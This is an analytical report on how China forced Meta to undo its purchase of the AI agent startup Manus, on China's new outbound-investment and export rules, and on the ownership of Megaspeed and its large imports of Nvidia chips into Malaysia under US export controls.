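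At launch Manus ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several fine-tuned Qwen models, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI agent Manus uses Claude Sonnet and open-source technology*. By January 2026 it ran mainly on Claude. It seems never to have trained a large model from scratch.

Manus did need some computing power for the Qwen models and the virtual machines. Early users complained that the service was slow and crashed, which Fortune (2025) attributed to limited computing resources. But Manus could rent what it needed. It already kept its data on Western companies' cloud servers outside China while many of its staff were still in Beijing and Wuhan, and US rules at the time generally allowed Chinese companies to rent chips abroad. Better computing in Singapore may have been convenient, but access to American models was much more important.

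Chris McGuire, a former US official who helped design the chip and investment rules, told The Wire China that Manus's core product "would have disappeared" if the company had remained Chinese. That probably overstates the case slightly, because Ji had designed Manus to work with different models, and the abandoned Chinese version suggests that some form of it could have run on Qwen. It is unclear whether customers abroad would have paid as much for that version.

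### Anthropic's ownership rule

American model developers such as OpenAI mostly restrict access by location. In September 2025 Anthropic also began restricting it by ownership. It stopped serving any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in China or another unsupported region, "regardless of where they operate", according to RTÉ. A Chinese company therefore cannot get around the rule by setting up a subsidiary in Singapore. Anthropic argued that governments in these regions can legally compel companies to share data and help their intelligence agencies, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*.

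The rule is narrower than it first appears because the reported wording counts companies, not individual citizens. In the earlier example, two engineers own 60% of their startup and a Chinese fund owns 40%. We can now assume that the engineers have really moved to Singapore.

| Test | What makes a company Chinese | The engineers' company |
|---|---|---|
| US chip rules | It or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China | Apparently not Chinese |
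| US outbound investment rules | Registered, headquartered or managed in China, or at least 50% held by Chinese persons, including citizens | Chinese |
| Anthropic's terms | More than 50% owned by companies headquartered in China or another unsupported region | Apparently not Chinese |

The Wire China treats Anthropic's continued supply of Claude as one sign that American firms no longer saw Manus as Chinese. But the supply may have continued only because Chinese companies held half of Manus or less. The article also suggests that the new rule may have pushed Manus to leave, but the founders had moved four months earlier, so the rule could at most have encouraged them to finish cutting their ties to China.

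### What still tied Manus to China

In early January 2026, just after the sale to Meta, Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology still existed, with Xiao as its legal representative and second-largest shareholder. Its Chinese version of Monica, at Monica.cn, was still running. Meta said it would be wound down but gave no date.

Manus's backers included the Chinese venture firms HongShan and ZhenFund and the internet group Tencent, according to Caproasia's *Singapore-Based AI Agent Startup Manus AI Reviewing to Raise $1 Billion* (2026). Meta promised that no Chinese ownership would remain after its purchase of Manus, so some had lasted until then.

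The founders had kept control throughout 2025 and were still Chinese citizens. Xiao now had a long-term visa and a home address in Singapore.

Manus's engineers had also built the original product in China. Marina Zhang argues that a technology's nationality depends on where people write the code and train the algorithms, regardless of the holding company's address. Cui said Chinese regulators should examine which technologies the company's Chinese entities had sent abroad, when, and how.

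## China orders Meta's purchase of Manus undone

On December 29, 2025, Manus announced that it was joining Meta and would keep operating from Singapore. Neither company published a price, but press estimates ranged from $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Meta confirmed the next day that there would be "no continuing Chinese ownership interests" in Manus and that Manus would end its services and operations in China, according to Fortune (2025). The deal closed before the end of the month, and four months later China ordered the parties to undo it.

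### From the purchase to the order

China's Ministry of Commerce responded on January 8, 2026, by announcing that it would work with other departments to assess whether the purchase complied with Chinese law on export control, technology imports and exports, outbound investment, cross-border data transfers, and cross-border mergers. In Singapore, by contrast, Meta did not have to notify the competition regulator, because merger notification is voluntary there, as Deputy Prime Minister Gan (2026) told parliament in February in *Written reply to PQ on review on local AI start-up Manus' acquisition*.

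Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that Chinese regulators called the founders Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao to Beijing for meetings in March and then barred them from leaving the country (as relayed by Quartz, 2026). According to Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, a legal analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer, the Wall Street Journal instead described guidance not to leave for the time being, which is not a formal exit ban. The Foreign Ministry and the Commerce Ministry both said they were unaware of any such restriction. The difference was probably small for the two men, since ignoring advice from the officials reviewing their company would have been risky.

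That month, Meta said that the deal met all legal requirements and that it expected a good outcome. Former Manus employees kept working at Meta's Singapore office while the founders stayed in China.

The order came on April 27, a few weeks before a planned summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Beijing.

### The ground for the order

China's top planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), issued the one-sentence order through an office that reviews foreign investment for security risks. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) reported that the office had prohibited foreign investment in the "Manus acquisition project" and ordered the parties to revoke the deal. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson said only that China makes such decisions in accordance with its laws when asked about the order the next day, Xinhua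 reported.

The order gives no reasons, names no company and describes no procedure. But the office that issued it makes it fairly clear that the legal basis is China's security review of foreign investment. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) calls it the first prohibition China has disclosed under this system, whose current rules date from 2021.

Chambers reconstructs the legal argument roughly as follows:

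1. The Foreign Investment Law covers investment in China that a foreigner makes "directly or indirectly". Buying a foreign company that has a business in China can therefore count.
2. The review covers deals that give the investor actual control of a business in certain fields, including key technologies and important internet products and services.
3. If the reviewers find that the deal affects national security, they prohibit it, unless the investor accepts conditions that would remove the problem.
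4. If the deal has already gone through, the parties must dispose of the shares or assets by a deadline and restore the earlier situation.

The parties cannot appeal, but during a review they can answer questions, change the plan or withdraw it. The Chambers analysis infers that a prohibition usually follows failed talks, although nothing published shows whether there were talks over Manus.

Controls on technology exports were the obvious alternative, and the Commerce Ministry had listed them in January, but Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* notes that the NDRC did not use them. One reason may be that they fitted Manus badly. China keeps a catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires permission. At the time, its entry for AI interfaces covered only those designed specifically for Chinese and China's minority languages,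 whereas Manus sold a general agent to customers abroad.

An export case would also have concerned a different event from Meta's purchase. If engineers sent controlled code from the Beijing company to the Singapore company in 2025, that transfer was the export, and it happened months before the purchase. A finding against it would have made part of the relocation unlawful, but would not obviously have cancelled the sale. Similarly, the rules on outbound investment would concern any money, technology or intellectual property the Beijing company had put into the Singapore one, rather than Meta's purchase. Data rules would matter if important data or the personal information of people in China had left the country. The government has not announced a finding on any of these points.

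The order does not define the "Manus project", which could mean the shares, the code, the data, the team or all of them. It also does not identify the danger to national security, and it is unclear whether China would also have refused a buyer from another country, such as France.

### Was Manus still Chinese?

Meta maintained that the deal was lawful. Manus was Singaporean by most of the usual tests, with its headquarters in Singapore and no listed staff in China. No Chinese company appeared publicly on either side of the sale.

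China's position appears to depend on Manus's origins at Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, of which Xiao still held 28% in early 2025. Chambers suggests that by using the word "project", the regulators treated the work in Beijing, the move to Singapore and the sale to Meta as one continuous matter. On this view, Manus remained the same product, built by largely the same team, whichever company owned it.

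This argument has a gap, because the law covers foreign investment *within China*, and very little of Manus was there by the time of the sale. If a Chinese origin were enough, a company might never stop being subject to review. The Chambers analysis finds China's approach plausible, but concedes that nobody can say in advance how much connection to China is enough and that the order does not identify the legal link between Manus and China.

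The corporate chain may supply a narrower legal basis, because the Cayman parent also had a branch leading to a second Beijing company. If Meta bought the Cayman parent while that branch was still attached, it indirectly bought a Chinese company, and the law's text would apply without any argument about where the technology originated. Meta's promise to end Manus's operations in China implies that some remained. The original Beijing company was also still running its Chinese version of Monica in January.

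The public record does not show which companies Meta bought, so this is only a possibility. It also seems an unlikely reason for so broad an order, because Meta could have sold or closed the remaining Chinese companies and kept the rest. The NDRC wanted the whole purchase reversed, which suggests that its real concern was the technology and the people who had left.

Neither side's account is fully convincing. Meta was right about where Manus was located, but the law covers indirect investment, so location alone does not determine whether it applied. Manus had some connection to China, but China did not explain why that connection was strong enough.

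Other governments have also asserted authority over companies registered abroad. In 2020 the United States ordered ByteDance, whose parent is a Cayman company, to give up TikTok's US business. In 2001 the European Commission blocked a merger between two American companies, General Electric and Honeywell, because of its effect on the European market. Chambers makes both comparisons but acknowledges that the American link to TikTok was much more explicit. TikTok had about 170 million US users, and ByteDance had built the business partly by buying a US company. Congress also published its reasons for a later law forcing a sale, and the Supreme Court heard the company's challenge.

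China could not enforce its order inside Singapore. Gan wrote in *Written reply to PQ on protecting Singapore-domiciled companies from foreign regulatory overreach* that a state may make laws about conduct abroad, but that enforcing them in Singapore without its consent would breach its sovereignty. Singapore did not think China had done this. In July, Chee Hong Tat, the national development minister, said that the intervention had not violated local law and that Singapore respected the security concerns of both China and the United States, according to Caixin's *Singapore Says China Didn’t Violate Local Laws by Blocking the Meta-Manus Deal* (2026).

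In practice, China didn't need to act in Singapore. Two of the three founders were reportedly in China and unable to leave, and several of the investors that had sold to Meta were Chinese firms that would want to keep doing business in China. This leverage probably did more than the legal argument to get the purchase reversed.

### How the parties undid the sale

By June, Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and told its own staff to stop using the product. Stan (2026) reported in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* that the founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back. In July, Dina (2026) reported in *Tencent in talks to become Manus’ largest shareholder* that Tencent wanted the biggest stake.

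Earlier investors bought Manus from Meta for $2 billion, about what Meta had reportedly paid. A person close to Manus told Caixin that the buyers included Tencent, ZhenFund and HongShan (*Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer*, 2026). Benchmark, the largest shareholder before Meta's purchase, did not take part, and Tencent acquired its former stake. Benchmark presumably kept the money Meta had paid it.

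Returning Manus' shares is easier than dealing with the data its users produced while Meta owned the company. In *A Note to Our Users* (2026), Manus announced that it would delete data that certain users had generated since December 29, 2025, to meet "regulatory requirements in specific jurisdictions". The deletion ran over August 23 and 24, and affected users could back up their data first and restore it later. Deleting data cannot remove what Meta's engineers learned from working with the Manus team for several months.

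On September 1, Manus resumed independent operations, with Xiao, Ji and the third founder, Zhang Tao, back in charge, according to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026) ("Manus formally resumes independent operations, founding team back at the helm"). On October 8, its parent company announced a funding round of more than US$500 million (S$639 million), led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026).

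| | Before the sale | Under Meta | After the October 2026 round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest shareholder | Benchmark | Meta | Tencent, unless the new round changed this |
| Other known investors | Tencent, HongShan, ZhenFund | No Chinese owners, according to Meta | HongShan, ZhenFund, Boyu, IDG |
| Reported value | About $500 million in April 2025 | $2 billion to $2.5 billion | $4 billion was the reported target |

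AsiaOne cites a June report that Manus's annualized revenue had reached about $500 million, up from $100 million when Meta bought the company. Manus has since launched Cue, an app that gives AI agents their own phone numbers and digital wallets with spending limits.

Manus now has closer financial ties to China than before the sale. This could affect its access to the American models its product has depended on. The new shareholdings are not public, so it is unclear whether Manus now exceeds Anthropic's 50% limit on ownership by Chinese companies. That depends largely on how much the founders hold.

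Manus may also partly return to China. It intends to hire both in China and abroad, according to China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition* (2026). The June report said the company was considering a joint venture incorporated in China, which could prepare it for a Hong Kong stock market listing. A source told Reuters that the listing process would not begin before 2027. If the joint venture became the parent of the whole group and had its headquarters in China, US chip rules would treat Manus as a Chinese buyer.

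It is unclear where the founders are. Manus said in its September statement that they would continue to lead the company, but did not mention their location or any limits on their travel.

### New rules for companies that leave

The Manus order applied to one deal, but new Chinese rules on outbound investment cover many more companies. A State Council regulation that took effect on July 1, 2026, introduced a national security review for such investment. According to XBMA, a publisher on cross-border mergers, China's earlier reviews mainly covered foreign investment in China and did not directly address Chinese companies that moved technology, data or sensitive assets abroad through a restructuring or a new foreign headquarters.

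The review also covers later transfers and disposals of foreign investments and related assets, according to Haynes Boone's *China’s First Overarching Outbound Investment Regulation*. In the earlier example, where two engineers put a Cayman parent above their Beijing company, officials could now examine the restructuring when it happens and the business again when the owners try to sell it. With Manus, officials had to apply a law on foreign investment in China to a sale abroad.

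The founders might be able to get around the regulation by setting up the foreign company in their own names. In August the NDRC proposed detailed rules that would cover individuals as well as companies, according to Caixin's *China’s Draft Outbound Investment Rules Target Individuals, Tighten Oversight* (2026).

Manus does not explain all of this. The Next Web's *China formalises tougher outbound-investment rules after the Meta-Manus blockade* says the new rules write the approach from that case into law, so that China's authority over a technology depends on where it originated. Geopolitechs' *The End of "Business Only" Overseas Expansion* points to older problems, including inconsistent decisions by local officials and important concepts that had no basis in higher-level law. The two explanations are compatible, and the sale may have made a reform that China already needed more urgent.

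China is also revising its controls on technology exports. On October 16 it published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its catalogue of controlled technologies. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) describes the main categories. Under the draft, China would ban exports of AI agents designed for highly sensitive settings such as national defense, and of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data. It could restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters or with certain world-leading capabilities.

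A startup like Manus might still fall outside these particular categories, because its agent does ordinary office work and runs mainly on other companies' models. According to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026), the draft also separates the transfer of technology from access to a service, and leaves some digital services outside the controls on large models. A company in Hangzhou might therefore be free to sell subscriptions to foreigners but need permission to send the underlying code to a sister company in Singapore.

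China does not seem to have issued a formal rule on incoming foreign investment specific to AI companies. Bloomberg reported in April that regulators planned to ask technology firms to turn down American capital. Xinhua's *China never barred tech firms from accepting foreign investment* (2026) reports that an NDRC spokesperson denied on May 22 that China had ever required firms to refuse foreign money, and added that foreign investment must not harm national security. Denying a requirement does not rule out informal advice, which was reportedly also how officials kept the Manus founders in the country.

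### The effect on other founders and investors

Lawyers and commentators have made many predictions about the order, but there is less evidence of what people have done. Dylan Loh of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore said Beijing was clearly signalling that it would act to prevent leaks of talent, data and capital, according to the university's *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI firm Manus* (2026). The Next Web concludes that a Singapore or Cayman parent no longer reliably protects a startup from Chinese review when a foreign buyer makes an offer. This seems right about the legal risk, but it does not show how many founders have changed their plans.

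Fewer changes have been documented. According to Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026), China's securities regulator has tightened its treatment of "red chip" structures, in which a foreign parent owns a Chinese business and lists its shares, usually in Hong Kong. Such a parent closely resembles the Cayman companies that startups use when they relocate, so the change makes one common route to a stock market listing harder. Manus's interest in a Chinese joint venture fits this trend, although the company had less choice than most.

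No other founder seems to have said publicly that the order stopped a planned move. Chinese AI companies were still expanding into Singapore in the autumn, though at least one, Moonshot AI, was opening an overseas office rather than moving its headquarters.

*The prohibition of the Manus acquisition is not a prohibition on AI*, a commentary from the state media account Yuyuan Tantian, argues that companies remain free to go abroad. The order is consistent with that claim. China took no visible action against Manus when it moved its headquarters and closed its offices in 2025, and acted only after an American company had bought the whole business. Under the July regulation, however, founders can no longer assume that officials will wait for a sale before acting.

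## Who owned and ran Megaspeed

Unlike Manus, which moved to Singapore, Megaspeed began there as a unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud computing company. In 2023 the unit took the name Megaspeed and changed owners twice. By the end of that year, its sole owner on paper was a Singaporean.

Megaspeed's purchases of Nvidia hardware would have been illegal if it had still been a Chinese company's subsidiary, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025). US officials have been investigating its ownership structure for more than a year, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

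### Two sales in 2023

Megaspeed's original parent, 7Road Holdings, is a Cayman company listed in Hong Kong, according to its *Discloseable Transaction*. The New York Times found the Chinese central government and several local governments among 7Road's owners. In a letter to the US commerce secretary, Senator Tom Cotton (2025) called 7Road "government-owned". The Times's finding doesn't establish that, since a government can hold a small stake in a listed company.

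*Who is Megaspeed?* (Thairath Online, 2025) summarizes Bloomberg's December 2025 findings on the company's two sales. Five months after the first US chip controls, 7Road sold Megaspeed, its Singapore unit, to Huang Le Ltd., a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Huang Le, better known as Alice Huang. In November 2023, Huang Le Ltd. sold Megaspeed to a Singapore shell company (one with no real business of its own) owned by Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean who also goes by James Tan.

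| Period | Direct owner | Person or group behind the owner | Registered head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until about March 2023 | 7Road | Investors including Chinese state bodies | Not reported |
| March to November 2023 | Huang Le Ltd., British Virgin Islands | Alice Huang | Huang, as managing director |
| From November 2023 | A Singapore shell company | Tan Yong Pong | Tan, the sole director by October 2025 |

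The first sale may not have been enough to satisfy the headquarters test. Huang is a resident of Hong Kong, which counts as China under US export rules. If she lived and ran her company there in 2023, Megaspeed's ultimate parent was arguably still headquartered in China. A Singaporean owner with a Singapore holding company would have looked much safer to a seller.

The second sale also came weeks after BIS widened the chip restrictions in October 2023. The timing of both sales fits an attempt to avoid the restrictions, but 7Road may have had ordinary reasons to sell a foreign unit, and neither 7Road nor Huang seems to have explained the sales publicly. The prices do not seem to be public.

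Reporters from the Times went to the address of Tan's shell company and found an accounting firm in Singapore, where the staff did not know how to reach him. Cheong and Lim (2025), in *The Megaspeed Mystery*, looked for Tan's company Monster Investment and arrived at a co-working space, where a receptionist had no record of it. Monster Investment is probably the same shell company at a different address, though Tan may own two shell companies.

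Another Singapore company, Swiftdata Pte. Ltd., does not appear in the published accounts of these sales. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) reports that BIS put it on the Entity List together with Megaspeed in November 2026. Swiftdata does not seem to be an earlier name for Megaspeed, because the rule lists the two separately and gives "7Road International" as Megaspeed's other name. It may be a sister company or a subsidiary, but being listed together does not prove common ownership, since BIS also included Apex Enterprise Solutions, which belongs to Megaspeed's customer Alibaba.

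Speedmatrix is Megaspeed's subsidiary in Malaysia and its main importer of chips. The group also has units in Thailand and Indonesia.

### Alice Huang's role

Company filings listed Huang as managing director for eight months, but she continued to represent Megaspeed to Nvidia, its most important supplier, after that. In June 2024, seven months after the filings stopped listing her, she was at a bar in Taipei with a group of technology executives. One of them, Parker Schmitt, told The New York Times that she offered to get Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation), to join them, and that he appeared immediately. A person close to Nvidia said he had already planned to come. A photograph from May 2025 shows her and Jensen Huang leaving a business dinner in Taipei.

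Official descriptions of Alice Huang's role are stronger evidence that she ran Megaspeed than her contacts are. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) describes her as chief executive, chairperson and "one of the key controllers" of Megaspeed during the police investigation that began in February 2025. According to Bot Mutiny, a joint statement by the US commerce and justice departments also describes her as chief executive in June 2025. Officials from both countries interviewed her that month. The Singapore ministry's wording implies that there were other controllers, but the ministry does not name them.

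Cotton's letter of October 2025 called Tan the chief executive, as did Bloomberg that December. These accounts may be consistent with the official ones, since Megaspeed says Huang left in August 2025 and Tan may have taken the title after her. A human resources manager at Megaspeed told the Times that Huang had stepped down because of commitments to other businesses. By then, the police had been investigating the company for about six months.

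Before joining Megaspeed, Huang was executive director of a Shanghai fund that had invested in 7Road and had links to state-backed firms. The buyer in the first sale had therefore worked for one of the seller's investors, which makes the sale look less like a full separation from 7Road. A biography on a former employer's social media says she had also been a reporter for Chinese state television and a private banker, but the Times could not confirm either job.

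Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told a White House official around August 2026 that she was "not as important" in Megaspeed as she made out, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*. Singapore police had concluded almost the opposite, that she had downplayed her role to them. Nvidia was hardly a neutral source. In November 2026 Jensen Huang admitted to an affair with her and resigned, and the board brought him back 11 days later.

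### Managers in China and quiet offices

Tan's registered home is in the east of Singapore. When Cheong and Lim visited, a relative said he did not live there and was believed to be in China. According to The New York Times, business records and his social media account suggested he was in Shanghai.

Megaspeed's registered office is in the Ocean Financial Centre, an expensive tower in Singapore's business district. Times reporters who visited on a weekday in the autumn of 2025 found two employees and several groups of empty desks. The human resources manager said that Tan never came in and that she had met few of the directors, most of whom lived in China and seldom visited. The register showed only one director, so she was presumably counting senior managers or directors of other companies in the group. Cheong and Lim saw no activity when they visited that October.

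In Malaysia, the address on Speedmatrix's import papers belonged to a run-down shopfront outside Kuala Lumpur, which had a construction company's sign. Speedmatrix also had a working office, with reflective windows and fingerprint scanners, on an upper floor of a shopping mall in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. When the Times reporter asked an administrator there what the company did, she answered, "It's not clear," and she said she had no contact with her bosses.

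Empty desks are weak evidence against Megaspeed, because a neocloud can rent out thousands of chips with few office workers, and the company did have hardware in large data centers in Johor. The manager's remarks about the directors are more damaging because they concern where people ran the company from. If Tan directed Megaspeed from Shanghai and Huang from Hong Kong, its real headquarters was arguably in China, despite its leased office in Singapore. But the public evidence for this comes largely from one employee and a relative, and neither claimed to know where decisions were made.

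### How much Megaspeed bought

Nvidia made Megaspeed an Nvidia Cloud Partner four days after Tan's company took it over. That is very little time to check a new owner, so Nvidia had probably been assessing Megaspeed while Huang still owned it. Megaspeed ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash, enough to buy about 23 servers with H100 chips at the prices it later paid.

Large shipments began in June 2024. Published totals for the purchases range from about $2 billion to $13.3 billion, mostly because they count different things.

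| Figure | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| About $2 billion | June 2024 to June 2025 | More than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology to Speedmatrix in Malaysia |
| About $787 million | November 2025 | At least 17,544 GB300 chips imported into Malaysia |
| At least $4.6 billion | 2023 to November 2025 | About 136,000 Nvidia chips imported into Malaysia and Indonesia |
| $13.3 billion | 2024 and 2025 | 110 internal contract approvals, including deposits, leases and loans |

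The $2 billion figure comes from The New York Times, which used Malaysian trade records. About half of that amount arrived in the first three months. The total was nearly 2% of Nvidia's annual worldwide data center sales, which the Times put at roughly $115 billion.

Bloomberg's later figure of $4.6 billion covers a longer period and a second country. If Bloomberg included the November 2025 imports, they account for $787 million of the difference. The remaining $1.8 billion or so presumably consists of imports into Indonesia, imports by other companies in the group and any shipments between July and October 2025. Indonesia and the other companies probably make up most of that amount, because the Times reported that advanced chips had stopped arriving by late July.

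EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* gives a range of $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion since 2023 and a count of more than 136,000 chips. The count suggests that the higher figure describes roughly the same shipments as Bloomberg's.

The $13.3 billion figure comes from internal records that Reuters reviewed. It covers more than hardware purchases, although AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) describes it as the value of contracts for Nvidia hardware. The breakdown in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) includes an $897 million lease on data center space and about $300 million in agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries. The total could also count the same servers twice, once when Speedmatrix orders them and again when a customer puts down a deposit.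 Reuters could not establish which deals went ahead. The best available figure for hardware that arrived is $4.6 billion.

### The route through Aivres

Most of the chips in the Times's records reached Megaspeed through Aivres Systems, a server maker in San Jose, California. Aivres bought Nvidia chips, sold servers containing them to Speedmatrix and shipped the servers to Malaysia. One air shipment from Los Angeles in June 2024 contained $25.4 million of servers with the H800, one of the China-specific chips that Washington restricted in October 2023.

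The largest orders from Aivres in the internal records are these:

- 3,450 servers with H100 chips, in two orders worth $843 million.
- 3,066 servers with H200 chips, in two orders worth about $746 million.
- 249 computing modules with GB300 chips for $804 million, plus $136 million of components for them.

The H100 and H200 orders total about $1.6 billion, which is consistent with the Times's finding that Aivres supplied most of the roughly $2 billion in imports.

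What made the route controversial was Aivres's connection to Inspur, one of China's largest server makers. WireScreen, a corporate data platform, identifies Aivres as Inspur's US subsidiary, while AsiaOne refers more cautiously to "ownership ties". The companies had different legal positions when the main shipments took place:

| Company | Part in the trade | Status under US export rules at the time |
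|---|---|---|
| Inspur | Reported parent of Aivres | On the Entity List since 2023, over supplying technology to China's military |
| Aivres | Seller and exporter | American company, not itself on the list |
| Speedmatrix | Importer in Malaysia | Not on the list until November 2026 |
| Megaspeed | Parent of Speedmatrix | Not on the list until November 2026 |

Nvidia could not sell controlled chips to Inspur without a license. Legal experts told the Times that Nvidia could sell them freely to Aivres, because Aivres was in California and recorded its sales as an American company. The 50% ownership rule of September 2025 came after most of the shipments, and it is unclear whether the rule would have applied to a company inside the United States.

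Sending the servers on to Malaysia was also allowed, as long as the buyer was not Chinese. Whether the main purchases were legal therefore depended less on Aivres than on whether Megaspeed was really headquartered outside China and whether it was buying for a Chinese company. Reuters could not establish whether Megaspeed's suppliers obtained any US licenses they needed.

Supplies apparently continued after Nvidia had cut Megaspeed off. Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments to the company in June 2025, apart from parts and replacements that the Commerce Department later allowed. Yet the GB300 order from Aivres is dated July 2025, and GB300 chips arrived in Malaysia that November. Nvidia's standard GB300 rack holds 72 chips, so the order's 249 racks would hold 17,928, at about $44,850 per chip. The November imports had almost exactly the same price per chip and amounted to 98% of the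 order by both number and value.

These were very likely the same goods. If so, Megaspeed was still getting new Nvidia hardware through a server maker five months after the ban. It is unclear whether Nvidia had told Aivres about the ban, or whether Aivres already had the chips. By December 2026 Nvidia was completing a review of Aivres and said it did not plan to sell to the company. Aivres and Inspur did not respond to requests for comment from the Times or Reuters.

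Singapore police have also sought information about the American server supplier Supermicro. The Ministry of Home Affairs does not say whether Supermicro sold to Megaspeed or to one of the other companies under investigation.

### Who paid for the chips

Megaspeed's recorded imports were worth about 800 times its cash at the end of 2023. In October 2025, The New York Times could not determine where the money for the imports came from. The internal records now indicate that customers paid in advance, which partly explains the funding.

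The Straits Times reports two entries from March 2025 for refundable deposits from Alibaba's Apex. One is $2.12 billion for 615 computing modules, and the other is $1.52 billion for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB300. AsiaOne calls the second an order rather than a deposit. Both entries amend the same agreement and may overlap, so adding them could overstate the total.

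The deposits come to about $3.45 million per unit. Speedmatrix's July order from Aivres cost about $3.2 million per GB300 module, or $3.8 million with the extra components. If the units are comparable, the customer's deposits covered roughly the full price of the hardware, and Megaspeed needed little of its own money to buy it.

Two older entries may show the same arrangement. Speedmatrix ordered 2,248 servers with H200 chips from Aivres, and Apex signed a $445 million agreement covering 2,248 computing modules. Such an unusual number is unlikely to match by chance, so Megaspeed probably ordered those servers for one customer.

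Cloud companies commonly ask for deposits, and paying one does not make a customer an owner. But US rules introduced in 2023 were meant to limit shipments of restricted chips acquired on behalf of Chinese companies. A neocloud that buys chips with a Chinese customer's money, in the quantity that customer ordered, is much more open to the accusation that it is buying on the customer's behalf than one that builds a data center before looking for customers.

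Some of the financing remains unexplained. The records mention loans involving the Indonesian subsidiary, but the published summaries do not identify the lenders. The March 2025 deposits cannot have paid for the first billion dollars of chips, which arrived in the summer of 2024. The Information's *How JPMorgan, Citi Missed Megaspeed Risks* concerns a $2.8 billion bank loan made in 2025 to a data center operator that did business with Megaspeed, not to Megaspeed itself.

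### Nvidia's and Megaspeed's replies

Nvidia told The New York Times in October 2025 that there was no evidence of its chips being smuggled into China. Its compliance team had looked into Megaspeed and concluded that the company that owned and operated it was based outside China, "with no China shareholders". After visiting Megaspeed's facilities again that week, Nvidia described it as "a small commercial cloud", though by Bloomberg's count it was the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

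The statement about shareholders may well be accurate. Tan is Singaporean and appears as the owner through his own company, and no published evidence shows that he holds the shares for anyone else. But having no Chinese shareholders would not satisfy the headquarters test. Nvidia's assurance that people outside China ran the company also conflicts with what Megaspeed's human resources manager said about its directors.

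Nvidia officials also told the Times that Megaspeed had raised no red flags. Aaron Bartnick, who worked on technology security in the Biden administration, said it had raised many, including its claims about ownership and its possible ties to blacklisted companies. Bartnick's view better fits the facts available in 2023, when Megaspeed, which had recently belonged to 7Road, changed hands twice and had only $5.7 million in cash. The Times's report does not mention that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed about four months before making its October statement.

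Megaspeed has said throughout that it is based in Singapore and complies with all applicable laws, including US export controls. Bot Mutiny reported that in the autumn of 2026 the company hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation and said no verifiable evidence supported the reports about it. Megaspeed did not respond when Reuters asked about the internal records.

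## Where Megaspeed's chips went and who used them

Megaspeed's critics make two accusations that are often conflated: that it smuggled Nvidia chips into China, and that it kept the chips in Southeast Asia and rented them to Chinese companies. The evidence for renting is much stronger, but only smuggling would clearly breach US law.

### What the law allowed

| What a company did between 2023 and 2025 | Status under US rules |
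|---|---|
| Sent H100, H200 or Blackwell chips to China | Illegal without a license |
| Rented chips in Malaysia to a Chinese company | Generally legal |
| Bought chips on behalf of a Chinese company | Possibly illegal, even if the chips stayed in Malaysia |

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, notes in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that providers renting out chips still had to respect restrictions on end use and screen customers against sanctions lists. A New York Times article, republished by ABS News Service as *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025), reported that Megaspeed's data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia appeared to serve customers in China remotely. The article added that this is not necessarily illegal, but can be if a company does it on a Chinese company's behalf.

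Apex, an Alibaba subsidiary, seems to have paid in advance for particular machines, which puts it somewhere between an ordinary renter and a company having chips bought on its behalf.

### Bloomberg's count

In December 2025 Bloomberg compared the number of chips (GPUs) Megaspeed had imported with the number Nvidia had found at Megaspeed's sites. The import figure came from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records compiled by Big Trade Data, according to Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025). These records showed at least 136,000 chips by November 2025. Nvidia's figure came from inventory details it had given US officials. Epoch AI quotes Bloomberg's description of machines equivalent to "some 86,000 GPUs". That leaves about 50,000 chips, or 37% of the imports, that Nvidia had not catalogued.

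The missing chips were probably mostly Blackwells, the most powerful kind. More than half of the imports were Blackwells, but Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand of them in the data centers. "More than half" could refer to the number of chips or to their value. If it refers to number, fewer than 68,000 older chips arrived, which is less than the roughly 80,000 Nvidia apparently catalogued. The figures fit better if it refers to value. At the price Megaspeed paid for its GB300s, half of the $4.6 billion total would buy about 51,000 Blackwells. That would leave about 85,000 older chips, nearly all of which Nvidia would have found.

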